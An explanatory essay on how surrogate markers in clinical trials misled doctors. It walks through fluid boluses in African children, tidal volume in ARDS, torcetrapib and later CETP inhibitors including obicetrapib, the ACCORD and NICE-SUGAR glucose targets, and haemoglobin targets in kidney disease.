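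After one hour, signs of poor circulation had disappeared in 43% of the children who received a bolus and 32% of the others. But *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* reports that by 48 hours a higher proportion of the bolus group had died. The relative risk was 1.45 (confidence interval 1.13 to 1.86), or about one extra death for every 31 children given a bolus. Death rates were similar for the two bolus fluids. The safety committee stopped recruitment in January 2011, before the trial reached its planned 3,600 children.

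The one-hour reading did predict survival. Among children whose circulation had recovered, 4% went on to die within 48 hours, against 10% of those whose circulation had not. Suppose the fluid had affected survival only by changing this reading. The expected death rates after the first hour would have been

- with a bolus: 0.43 × 4% + 0.57 × 10% = 7.4%
- without: 0.32 × 4% + 0.68 × 10% = 8.1%

A researcher with only the one-hour results could therefore have predicted that boluses would prevent about one death in twelve.

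Maitland and colleagues found that boluses were associated with more deaths both among children whose circulation had recovered (relative risk 1.98) and among those whose circulation had not (1.67). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fluid itself changed who was in each group. A child who recovers only because of the bolus is probably sicker than children who recover unaided, and less sick than those who do not recover even with fluid. Moving her into the recovered group therefore makes both groups sicker on average, even if the bolus has no effect on anyone's survival. The case against boluses rests on the comparison of all the children as randomised, which does not have this problem.

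Maitland and colleagues had expected any harm to come from fluid overload, meaning water in the lungs or swelling of the brain. Reviewers who did not know which treatment each child had received classified the 297 deaths in the first 48 hours by cause.

| Main event before death | Bolus (2,097 children) | No bolus (1,044 children) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapse of the circulation | 96 (4.6%) | 27 (2.6%) |
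| Respiratory failure | 47 (2.2%) | 14 (1.3%) |
| Brain (coma, signs of swelling) | 44 (2.1%) | 19 (1.8%) |
| Other or unknown | 34 (1.6%) | 16 (1.5%) |
| All deaths | 221 (10.5%) | 76 (7.3%) |

About three fifths of the excess deaths came from circulatory collapse, which the fluid was supposed to treat. Maitland and colleagues concluded that fluid overload was not the main cause, and Myburgh and Finfer (2013) agreed in an accompanying commentary, *Causes of death after fluid bolus resuscitation*. That seems right for the brain, but the numbers are less clear for the lungs. Respiratory deaths were 1.7 times as common with a bolus, close to the 1.8 times for circulatory deaths, and the respiratory difference missed statistical significance mainly because there were fewer such deaths.

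One explanation for the extra deaths is that the poor circulation was protective. When blood flow is low, the body narrows the vessels to the skin and limbs, which maintains the supply to the heart and brain. Maitland and colleagues suggest that this response may have sustained the children through a long illness before they reached hospital, and that reversing it abruptly killed some of them. Blood returning to tissue that has been deprived of it can injure the tissue and release inflammatory substances into the rest of the body. The fluid may also have weakened the heart directly or made the blood more acid. Among children with severe shock or acidosis and no breathing or brain problems, 10% died with a bolus and 3% without, which is consistent with several of these explanations. The hospitals had no equipment for monitoring the heart continuously, so the researchers could not determine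 which explanations were correct.

Researchers dispute how far the result applies elsewhere. *Fluid Bolus Therapy in Pediatric Sepsis* points out that about 70% of the children did not meet the World Health Organization's stricter definition of shock, and that the hospitals had no intensive care. A ventilator and drugs to support the heart might have saved some of the children who collapsed. Maitland and colleagues reply that harm appeared under every definition of shock they examined, and suggest that large boluses may be part of why children in rich countries need such support. The trial cannot settle how to treat children whose blood pressure has already fallen severely, because it enrolled only 29 of them and all received a bolus.

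### Smaller breaths on the ventilator

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflamed lungs fill with fluid and the patient needs a ventilator. The traditional method, described in Wiedemann and Arroliga's *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, aimed for adequate oxygen and a normal level of carbon dioxide in the blood. To achieve this, doctors set the ventilator to deliver 10 to 15 ml of air per kilogram of body weight with each breath, although a healthy person at rest takes 6 or 7. The disease damages the lung unevenly, so most of a large breath goes into the parts that still work and may overstretch them. Smaller breaths would spare the lung but clear less carbon dioxide, and the carbon dioxide that remains makes the blood more acidic.

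The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, randomised 861 ventilated patients to breaths of 12 ml or 6 ml per kilogram. Patients on the smaller breaths had higher blood carbon dioxide, averaging 40 to 45 mm Hg against 35 to 40, and somewhat worse oxygen readings in the first days. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reports that 31.0% of them died, against 39.8% of patients on the larger breaths, or about one fewer death for every 11 patients.

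The blood gases were a poor guide because few of these patients die from a lack of oxygen. Wiedemann and Arroliga, two of the trial's investigators, estimated that respiratory failure itself causes about 16% of ARDS deaths. In the rest, inflammatory substances spread from the lungs through the bloodstream and other organs fail. One of those substances, interleukin-6, fell further in patients given small breaths. Their kidneys also did better, but only after the first four days, so a trial that measured kidney function for only those days would have missed the benefit.

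The measures meant to warn doctors of lung damage did not work either. Most experts considered a ventilator safe if the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath stayed below 35 cm of water, and the average in the large-breath group was below that. Punctured lungs were equally common in both groups.

*Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence* argues that 12 ml was above what most doctors used, so the trial may show that very large breaths kill, not that 6 ml is best. The investigators set each breath by a weight calculated from the patient's height, because lungs do not grow when a person gains fat or fluid. The patients' measured weight was about 20% higher, so 12 ml per calculated kilogram was about 10 ml per measured kilogram, at the bottom of the traditional range. This partly answers the objection, which still holds for sizes between 6 and 12 ml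 because the trial did not test them.

Three earlier trials of smaller breaths had found no benefit, but they enrolled just 52 to 120 patients each. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 460 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference that the ARDS Network found.

### How a proxy rejects a good treatment

Researchers would have rejected both small breaths and beta-blockers if they had judged the first by blood gases in the early days and the second by the strength of the heartbeat in the early weeks. In his Institute of Medicine talk, Fleming says this kind of error arises when a treatment works through a route the marker does not measure, as interferon gamma did. With small breaths and beta-blockers, the markers even got worse at first.

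Wrongly rejecting a helpful treatment because it worsens a marker is harder to discover than wrongly accepting a harmful one because it improves a marker. Once a harmful treatment is in wide use, someone may eventually test its effect on deaths, as happened with the heart rhythm drugs. But researchers usually drop a treatment that worsens its marker after a small early trial, so nobody runs the large trial that would show its benefit. The known cases therefore probably understate how often proxies lead researchers to reject good treatments, and there is no good way to estimate by how much.

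The investigators tested small breaths despite the worse reading because they had a specific reason to expect a benefit. In animals, large breaths had torn the lining of the lungs and released inflammatory substances. The investigators let carbon dioxide rise, but raised the breathing rate to as many as 35 breaths a minute and gave bicarbonate where necessary to keep the blood from becoming too acid. They used the reading as a safety limit and judged the treatment by deaths and days off the ventilator. Doctors who lowered blood glucose in intensive care instead aimed for a normal value, and that too raised deaths.

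## Torcetrapib: a drug that raised HDL cholesterol

Doctors treat cholesterol mostly in people who feel well, to prevent heart attacks years later. Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries it to the tissues, but some of it lodges in artery walls and forms the deposits that cause heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries cholesterol back towards the liver for disposal.

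An early cholesterol drug, clofibrate, showed that better cholesterol readings could come with more deaths. Psaty, Weiss and colleagues (1999) report in *Surrogate End Points, Health Outcomes, and the Drug-Approval Process* that in men with high cholesterol, clofibrate cut the risk of ischaemic heart disease, the kind caused by narrowed arteries, by 20%, but total deaths rose by 44%. The effect on heart disease was roughly what doctors expected, but a pooled analysis of fibrates, the class of drugs that includes clofibrate, found 30% more deaths from causes other than coronary disease (95% confidence interval 8% to 56%).

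Partly because of clofibrate, the FDA encouraged the makers of the next class of drugs, the statins, to run long trials that counted heart attacks and other major events. Statins, which lower LDL, passed these trials. Psaty and colleagues concluded that relying on a surrogate is safest when the new drug resembles one that has already passed such a trial, preferably one of the same class. They noted the paradox that surrogates are also needed least in these cases.

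### The case for raising HDL

Once LDL was being treated, HDL was the obvious next target. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) cites population data in which an extra 15 mg of HDL cholesterol per decilitre of blood was associated with a 22% lower risk of coronary heart disease. An extra 15 mg is a large difference, since patients in the trials described below started at 40 to 50 mg.

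Researchers in Japan found that some people with extremely high HDL had inherited a lack of cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which suggested a way to raise HDL with a drug. CETP moves cholesterol from HDL into LDL and similar particles in exchange for triglycerides, another blood fat, so blocking it leaves more cholesterol in HDL and less in LDL. Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large trial. Rader (2007), in *Illuminating HDL*, recalls that many researchers expected CETP inhibitors to provide the ultimate test of whether raising HDL prevents heart disease.

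### The ILLUMINATE trial

The trial enrolled people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. Everyone first took the statin atorvastatin for several weeks, until their LDL was below 100 mg per decilitre. The investigators then randomised 15,067 of them to take either torcetrapib or a placebo alongside atorvastatin, and planned to follow them for about four and a half years.

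After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL had fallen by 25% (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*). HDL went from 49 to 83 mg per decilitre. If the link between HDL and coronary disease in the population figures were causal, that 34 mg rise alone would have cut coronary disease by about 43% (0.78 raised to the power 34/15 is 0.57).

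In the trial, 93patients died on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) for death and 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) for major cardiovascular events, meaning coronary death, heart attack, stroke or a hospital stay for unstable angina. The trial ended on 2 December 2006 because of these results, after a median follow-up of 550 days.

The groups were about equal in size, so this comes to one extra death for every 220 patients treated for a year and a half. The heart rhythm drugs in CAST caused one extra death for every 22 patients in ten months. No doctor could have noticed the harm from torcetrapib in ordinary practice.

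Two smaller trials of torcetrapib, RADIANCE 1 and 2, ran at the same time as ILLUMINATE. They used ultrasound to measure the thickness of artery walls in the neck, a marker closer to the disease than HDL. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52% in RADIANCE 1 but did not significantly slow thickening in either trial, and in RADIANCE 1 one stretch of artery wall grew thicker. The ultrasound was thus a better guide than HDL, but its results came out only after ILLUMINATE had closed.

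### Harm by another route

Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg. It also raised aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Blood potassium fell, and sodium and bicarbonate rose, as expected from extra aldosterone. According to Rader, aldosterone can also damage blood vessels directly by inflaming them and impairing their lining.

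Blocking CETP does not seem to cause these changes. The best evidence comes from rats, which do not make CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical review of the HDL hypothesis, reports that torcetrapib also raised their blood pressure, so the drug must have acted on something other than CETP. The next three CETP inhibitors raised systolic pressure by only 0.6 to 1.2 mm Hg.

It is less certain that these changes killed the patients. In the torcetrapib group, those whose potassium fell most or whose bicarbonate rose most were more likely to die, which supports the idea. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because how strongly patients reacted to the drug was not randomized. The same problem weakens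 the finding, which Rader called "tantalizing", that patients whose HDL rose most had the fewest cardiovascular events.

The causes of death are also hard to explain by blood pressure. Cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 on placebo, while infections killed 9 on torcetrapib and none on placebo. Those two causes account for 19 of the 34 extra deaths. Chance could easily produce the cancer difference. It is a poorer explanation for the infections, although comparing enough causes of death will turn up some large differences by chance. Rader suggested that blocking CETP might weaken immunity, because HDL binds bacterial toxins and the drug changes HDL's composition. But anacetrapib, which also blocked CETP, caused no excess of serious illness outside the heart and blood vessels when given to half of about 30,000 patients for four years. If torcetrapib did cause the infections, it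 probably did so through some mechanism other than blocking CETP.

Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, looked for such routes in stored blood. Three months of torcetrapib had changed the levels of 200 of the 986 proteins measured, and changes in blood fats could explain only about a third of these. Brody and colleagues used genetic data to identify, among the remaining proteins, six that affect blood pressure. Four had changed in a way that would raise it and two in a way that would lower it, a split that would often occur by chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the drug had many other effects than that any particular one was lethal. Barter and colleagues had concluded in 2007 that the mechanism was unknown and that they could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

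The same sceptical review argues that side effects cannot explain the trial's result, because they would have had to cause the extra events and also cancel the large benefit predicted from the cholesterol readings. But this assumes that higher HDL prevents heart attacks. If it doesn't, the only benefit to cancel was a modest one from lower LDL, perhaps 7% over so short a trial. Side effects that raised cardiovascular events by about a third would then be enough to produce the observed result.

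### Whether HDL protects the heart

Researchers can use genes to test whether HDL protects the heart, without giving anyone a drug. Children inherit gene variants from their parents by chance, so people with and without a given variant should be alike on average in other respects, much like the two groups in a randomised trial. If HDL protects the heart, people with a variant that raises it should have fewer heart attacks.

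Variants of the CETP gene at first seemed to confirm this. Armitage and colleagues describe a study by Nomura's group of people with one broken copy of the gene. Their HDL was about 23 mg per decilitre higher than other people's, and their odds of coronary disease were 30% lower (10% to 46%). Only 60 of the 58,469 people studied had a broken copy. Their LDL was also 12 mg per decilitre lower, so the study could not separate the effect of higher HDL from that of lower LDL.

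A Chinese study by Millwood's group came closer to doing so. It examined CETP variants that raised HDL but did not lower LDL. Among about 151,000 people, who had 24,373 heart attacks, strokes and other major vascular events, the variants had no detectable effect on the risk of these events (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.91 to 1.04). In 2012, Voight and colleagues found a similar result for the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. People with one variant of this gene have higher HDL and ordinary LDL, but they had no fewer heart attacks. Rader had listed blocking this enzyme as a promising way to raise HDL.

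Low HDL still predicts heart disease, probably because HDL tends to be low in people who are overweight, inactive or diabetic and who have more of the harmful particles in their blood. The genetic evidence does not settle what a drug would do, because a genetic variant acts from birth and a drug only from late middle age, but it is consistent with the trial results for later drugs.

### The later drugs of the class

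Three other companies had CETP inhibitors in development. Armitage and colleagues compare the four large trials. The table includes apolipoprotein B, a protein found on LDL and related particles. Each particle carries one copy, so the amount of the protein indicates the number of particles.

| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | Apolipoprotein B | Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Hazard ratio, major cardiovascular events |
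| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | −15% | +5.4 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, Dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +27% | 0% | +0.6 | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +132% | −19% | +1.2 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | +0.7 | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

Dalcetrapib best isolates the effect of HDL because it did not change LDL. Armitage and colleagues estimate that the drug should have cut cardiovascular events by about 11% if HDL protected the heart as much as expected from population data. The trial's confidence interval narrowly excludes a reduction that large. They still call the trial inconclusive because it stopped early and enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina, whose next event may depend less on cholesterol.

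Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain away. The drug more than doubled HDL, and in population data a rise that large is associated with about 60% less coronary disease. The trial found no benefit after a little over two years, a result that rules out even half that reduction.

Anacetrapib did reduce cardiovascular events, by 9%. The benefit appeared only after the second year, which may be why the shorter evacetrapib trial missed it. The fall in apolipoprotein B would predict a benefit of this size, which leaves no extra benefit to attribute to the doubling of HDL. The drug also accumulated in patients' body fat, and its maker, Merck, decided not to apply for approval.

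CETP inhibitors also distort LDL measurements. Laboratories usually calculate LDL cholesterol from other readings, assuming that triglycerides travel in a different kind of particle. These drugs change the distribution of cholesterol and triglycerides among the particles, which makes both the formula and the common direct tests overstate the fall in LDL. In REVEAL, a direct test showed a fall of 41%, while the more laborious reference method, which the investigators used on a subgroup, showed 17%. Someone relying on the direct test would have expected at least twice the benefit that the reference method implied.

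Torcetrapib and anacetrapib both raised HDL by a large amount and lowered apolipoprotein B almost equally. Yet torcetrapib caused cardiovascular events and anacetrapib prevented them, with confidence intervals that are far apart. The drugs' effects on cholesterol could not have revealed this difference. Torcetrapib failed for two separate reasons. Raising HDL does not itself protect patients, so the large expected benefit was never possible, and the molecule did harm unrelated to cholesterol. Without that harm, its results would probably have resembled those of evacetrapib or anacetrapib.

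### Obicetrapib

The fifth drug, obicetrapib, raises HDL by about 140%, but its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, presents it as a way to lower LDL. The company's poster *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL, not higher HDL.

The European Commission approved obicetrapib in September 2026, the drug's first approval anywhere, and Britain followed in November. Both approvals were based on reductions in LDL cholesterol. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) describes the benefit as lower LDL cholesterol than with placebo in two trials that each lasted a year, and lists hypertension among the most common side effects. The MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) reports reductions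 of 36% and 33%. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) describes the drug's tolerability as comparable to placebo.

Evidence on heart attacks is limited so far. The company reports 21% fewer cardiovascular events over a year in the larger of the two trials. But ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's Lipid-Lowering Effect Improves Cardiovascular Event Risk* reports only 123 patients with an event across both trials, too few to distinguish a 21% reduction from no reduction.

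A proper test, PREVAIL, is under way in more than 9,500 patients. According to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*, its monitoring board will review the data in early 2027, and the trial will run to the end of that year unless it stops early. The company has widened the main outcome to include all procedures to reopen a blocked artery, not only urgent ones. This adds events and so increases statistical power, but a planned procedure depends partly on a doctor's decision, which makes it a less objective outcome than a heart attack. To stop early for success, the trial must also show a benefit on a narrower secondary outcome. secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing, says the European approval requires the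 companies to submit PREVAIL's final results.

The case for obicetrapib is much stronger than the case for torcetrapib was. Several unrelated kinds of drug have prevented heart attacks by lowering LDL, and anacetrapib did so by blocking CETP. Psaty and colleagues proposed the rule that the best support for a surrogate is a successful drug of the same class. But torcetrapib also blocked CETP and lowered LDL, and it raised the death rate.

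## Blood sugar and haemoglobin treated to a target

At least part of torcetrapib's harm came from a side effect specific to that molecule. Doctors treating high blood sugar or anaemia, by contrast, can choose among several drugs or doses. They usually set a target blood sugar or haemoglobin level and adjust the treatment until the patient reaches it, so several large trials have compared a strict target with a looser one. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, point out that such a trial tests a complex strategy, which may have large effects besides the change in that level.

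### The ACCORD trial

Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached. Red cells live for about four months, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A single glucose measurement depends on how recently the person ate. An HbA1c below about 5.7% is normal, and 6.5% or more indicates diabetes.

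Researchers had good reason to expect that lowering HbA1c would prevent heart attacks. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, cite studies in which each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 15% to 20% higher cardiovascular risk. Trials had also shown that lowering HbA1c reduces damage to the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. In a British trial of people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, stricter blood sugar control over ten years cut that damage by 25%.

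The ACCORD trial enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Their average age was 62 and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in half of the patients and 7.0% to 7.9% in the rest, and could prescribe any approved diabetes drug. The results below come from *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), except those on heart attacks, which come from a review of the trial, *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* (2008).

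| | Strict target | Standard target | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median HbA1c after a year | 6.4% | 7.5% | |
| Non-fatal heart attacks | 186 | 235 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Non-fatal heart attack or stroke, or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

There was about one extra death for every 95 patients over three and a half years. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than for the heart rhythm drugs in CAST. But the interval makes a reduction in deaths very unlikely.

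Non-fatal heart attacks did fall, as expected from the observational studies. If the investigators had counted only those, they would have recommended the strict target. Even the main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, was slightly better in the strict group. A shorter trial would also have missed the harm, because death rates in the two groups were the same for the first two years. In the third year, the rate in the strict group was twice as high.

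In February 2008, the investigators moved everyone to the standard target on the advice of the trial's safety board, about two years earlier than planned. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports the survivors' later outcomes. According to a summary by Shaughnessy, total deaths no longer clearly differed between the groups, but patients who had started in the strict group still had 20% more cardiovascular deaths (3% to 39%). Including the later years would shrink any earlier difference, because both groups then had the same target.

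### What caused the extra deaths

ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes, reported its results in the same year as ACCORD. Its strict group reached almost the same HbA1c as ACCORD's but had no more deaths than its comparison group. A low HbA1c is therefore not enough to explain the extra deaths in ACCORD, and the two trials differed in several other ways.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
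| Median HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Already on insulin | 35% | almost none |
| HbA1c reached, strict group | 6.4%, within a year | 6.3%, more gradually |
| HbA1c reached, comparison group | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Severe low blood sugar, strict group | about 16% of patients | under 3% |
| Weight gain from strict treatment | substantial | not significant |

Low blood sugar is an obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, because it deprives the brain of fuel and can disturb the heart's rhythm. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* describes the harm in ACCORD as probably related to low blood sugar. Episodes that needed medical help were about three times as common with the strict target, affecting 3.1% of patients a year compared with 1.0%. Patients in the strict group who had a severe episode were more than twice as likely to die in a given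 year as those who had none.

But the pattern of deaths does not fit low blood sugar as the cause. Among patients who had at least one severe episode of low blood sugar, the death rate was higher in the standard group. The excess deaths under the strict target occurred among patients with no recorded episode. According to NEJM Journal Watch, few deaths in the trial were attributable to low blood sugar. This is weak evidence, because low blood sugar leaves no visible trace in the body and a doctor could easily mistake such a death for a heart attack.

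Another possible cause is the speed of treatment, since ACCORD's doctors lowered HbA1c much faster than ADVANCE's. But Riddle and colleagues found that, within the strict group, patients whose HbA1c fell furthest in the first year had a lower risk of death than those whose HbA1c hardly changed. Particular drugs could also have caused the deaths. The strict group took more of almost every drug, and 91% took rosiglitazone at some point, against 58% of the standard group. The ACCORD investigators could not link the deaths to rosiglitazone or any other drug.

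All these analyses compare patients who differed in more than the suspected cause, so none of them can confirm or rule out a cause. The extra deaths probably came from something in the overall strategy, which combined many drugs, frequent adjustments and a rapid fall in blood sugar, in patients who had had diabetes for ten years on average. ACCORD is not evidence that 6.4% is dangerous for someone who reaches it with diet and one drug.

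### Blood sugar in intensive care

Severe illness raises blood sugar even in people without diabetes, and the patients with the highest levels die more often. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at a single hospital, in which fewer patients died when staff used insulin to keep glucose at 80 to 110 mg per decilitre, roughly the normal range. A second trial by the same group, in 1,200 medical patients, found less illness but no fall in deaths. Professional organisations nevertheless recommended the strict range for intensive care generally. Keeping glucose in that range was also, for a time, a measure of hospital quality in the United States, according to *Quantity Over Quality*.

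The NICE-SUGAR trial then randomised 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to a blood sugar target of either 81 to 108 mg per decilitre or 180 mg or less. The two groups averaged 115 and 144 mg. After 90 days, 829 patients (27.5%) in the strict group and 751 (24.9%) in the other had died, or one extra death for every 38 patients given the strict target (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). At 28 days the difference was smaller, at 22.3% against 20.8%, and could have been due to chance.

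Severe low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the strict group and 0.5% of the other group. Most of the excess deaths were cardiovascular, so Finfer and colleagues suggested that lowering glucose with insulin may harm the heart and circulation. They had not collected the data to test this. Slightly more patients in the strict group received steroids, and the staff knew which target each patient had, so differences in other care may have contributed to the excess deaths.

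NICE-SUGAR's results may have differed from those of the 2001 trial because of how patients were fed. Patients in NICE-SUGAR received most of their calories through a tube into the gut, while many in the 2001 trial received theirs through a vein, which raises blood sugar and may make insulin more useful. The group that ran the 2001 trial later tested strict control in about 9,200 patients who received no early feeding by vein, and reported in 2023 that it made almost no difference to deaths. Severe low blood sugar was rare in that trial, so the harm in NICE-SUGAR may have depended on how its doctors reached the target. But neither NICE-SUGAR nor the 2023 trial gives a reason to aim for normal glucose.

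Advice on blood sugar targets changed quickly. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* reports that two American societies moved to a higher range in 2009, and that doctors then extended the range of 140 to 180 mg/dL to hospital patients who were not critically ill. NICE-SUGAR had not included such patients.

### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

Healthy kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. When the kidneys fail, patients become anaemic (they have too little haemoglobin) and feel exhausted. Most American patients on dialysis take epoetin, a manufactured form of the hormone, to partly correct the anaemia (Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis*). Doctors track either haemoglobin, in grams per decilitre of blood, or haematocrit, the percentage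 of blood volume taken up by red cells. The haematocrit figure is about three times the haemoglobin figure.

Raising very low haemoglobin to about 10 g/dL makes patients feel better. *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor and Its Role in the Management of Anemia* describes the natural inference that if partial correction helps, full correction should help more. Observational studies only partly supported it. *Influence of target hemoglobin in dialysis patients on morbidity and mortality* cites several in which patients with a haematocrit below 33% died more often, but also one in which patients at 36% to 39% did no better than those at 33% to 36%.

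Three large trials tested the inference.

| Trial | Patients | Haemoglobin targets | Result, higher against lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,265 on dialysis, with heart disease | 13–15 and 9–11 | 183 and 150 deaths |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 with kidney disease, not on dialysis | 13.5 and 11.3 | 52 and 36 deaths |
| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 with diabetes and kidney disease, not on dialysis | 13, and placebo with treatment only below 9 | 101 and 53 strokes |

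The Normal Hematocrit trial ended early. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, gives the published risk ratio for death or a heart attack as 1.3 and describes the increase as not statistically significant. The published confidence interval was 0.9 to 1.9. With 202 of these events in one group and 164 in the other, an ordinary 95% interval would be narrower, from about 1.06 to 1.60. The published interval probably allowed for the investigators' repeated analyses of the data, so readers who read it as an ordinary interval would have underestimated the evidence of harm.

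CHOIR's main outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure. It occurred in 125 patients with the higher target and 97 with the lower (hazard ratio 1.34, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). There were so few deaths that the difference in deaths alone could have been due to chance. TREAT tested darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin. Deaths were similar in the two groups, but the drug almost doubled the number of strokes, adding about one for every 42 patients over two and a half years. Patients on darbepoetin needed fewer blood transfusions and reported slightly less fatigue.

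It is less certain that the higher targets raise deaths than that they cause strokes and other cardiovascular events. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) pooled the Normal Hematocrit trial with eight later ones and found more deaths and more clotting with the higher targets. The British *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* cites separate pooled analyses for patients on and off dialysis, neither of which found a clear difference in deaths. In patients not on dialysis, cardiovascular events were 24% more common with the higher targets (confidence interval 2% to 51%). Splitting the trials leaves fewer deaths in each analysis, which makes a difference harder to detect, so the two sources conflict less than they seem to.

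Nobody has established how aiming for a higher haemoglobin level causes harm. More red cells make the blood thicker and more likely to clot, but reaching a higher target also requires larger doses of the hormone, which may raise blood pressure or act on the vessels directly. The trials changed the haemoglobin level and the dose together, so they cannot separate their effects.

Regulators responded by capping the target. According to *Effects of Erythropoietin Payment Policy on Cardiovascular Outcomes of Peritoneal Dialysis Patients*, the European Medicines Agency advised in 2007 that haematocrit should stay between 30% and 36%. In 2011 the FDA told doctors treating dialysis patients to reduce or interrupt the drug as haemoglobin approached 11 g/dL, and to use the lowest dose that would avoid transfusions.

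A more recent study, *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients*, used the records of 8,628 British dialysis patients to imitate a randomised trial. The method copies each patient's record into every target group, drops a copy once the patient's actual treatment no longer fits that target, and reweights the rest. Compared with a haemoglobin target of 9.5 to 11.5, the hazard ratio for death was 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) for a target of 10.5 to 12.5, and 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54) for 12.5 to 14.5. These estimates are imprecise, but they are compatible with a safe middle range and some danger above it. If so, the effect is non-linear, and a result from one part of the range is weak evidence about the next.

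### Patients who reached the target

Riddle and colleagues found that in ACCORD's strict group, the death rate was 66% higher for each extra percentage point of average HbA1c. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low HbA1c had killed patients. In the standard group, the death rate was 14% higher per point, which chance could explain. The strict target appeared more dangerous than the standard one only for patients whose HbA1c averaged above 7%, well above the strict target.

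The Normal Hematocrit trial had the same puzzling result. Within each group, patients with higher haematocrits died less often, but more patients died in the group treated to a higher target.

A hypothetical trial shows how this can happen. Each group has 6,000 robust patients and 4,000 frail ones. Being assigned to the strict target raises every patient's risk of death by a quarter, and reaching the target has no effect on survival. In that group, 90% of the robust patients reach the target but only 25% of the frail ones do, because their disease responds less to the drugs.

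| Deaths | Robust patients | Frail patients | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard target | 120 of 6,000 (2.0%) | 320 of 4,000 (8.0%) | 440 of 10,000 (4.4%) |
| Strict target | 150 of 6,000 (2.5%) | 400 of 4,000 (10.0%) | 550 of 10,000 (5.5%) |
| Strict, reached it | 135 of 5,400 (2.5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 235 of 6,400 (3.7%) |
| Strict, missed it | 15 of 600 (2.5%) | 300 of 3,000 (10.0%) | 315 of 3,600 (8.8%) |

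The strict target harmed every kind of patient, including those who reached it. Those who reached it still had a lower death rate (3.7%) than those in the strict group who missed it (8.8%), and a lower rate than the standard group as a whole, because most of them were robust to begin with. A doctor who looked only at the strict group would wrongly conclude that reaching the target more than halves the risk.

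Patients were randomly assigned a target, but their health affected whether they reached it, so only the comparison between the full groups is randomised. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many measured differences between patients, such as weight change and severe low blood sugar, but some aspects of frailty are not recorded in any trial. They urged caution for this reason.

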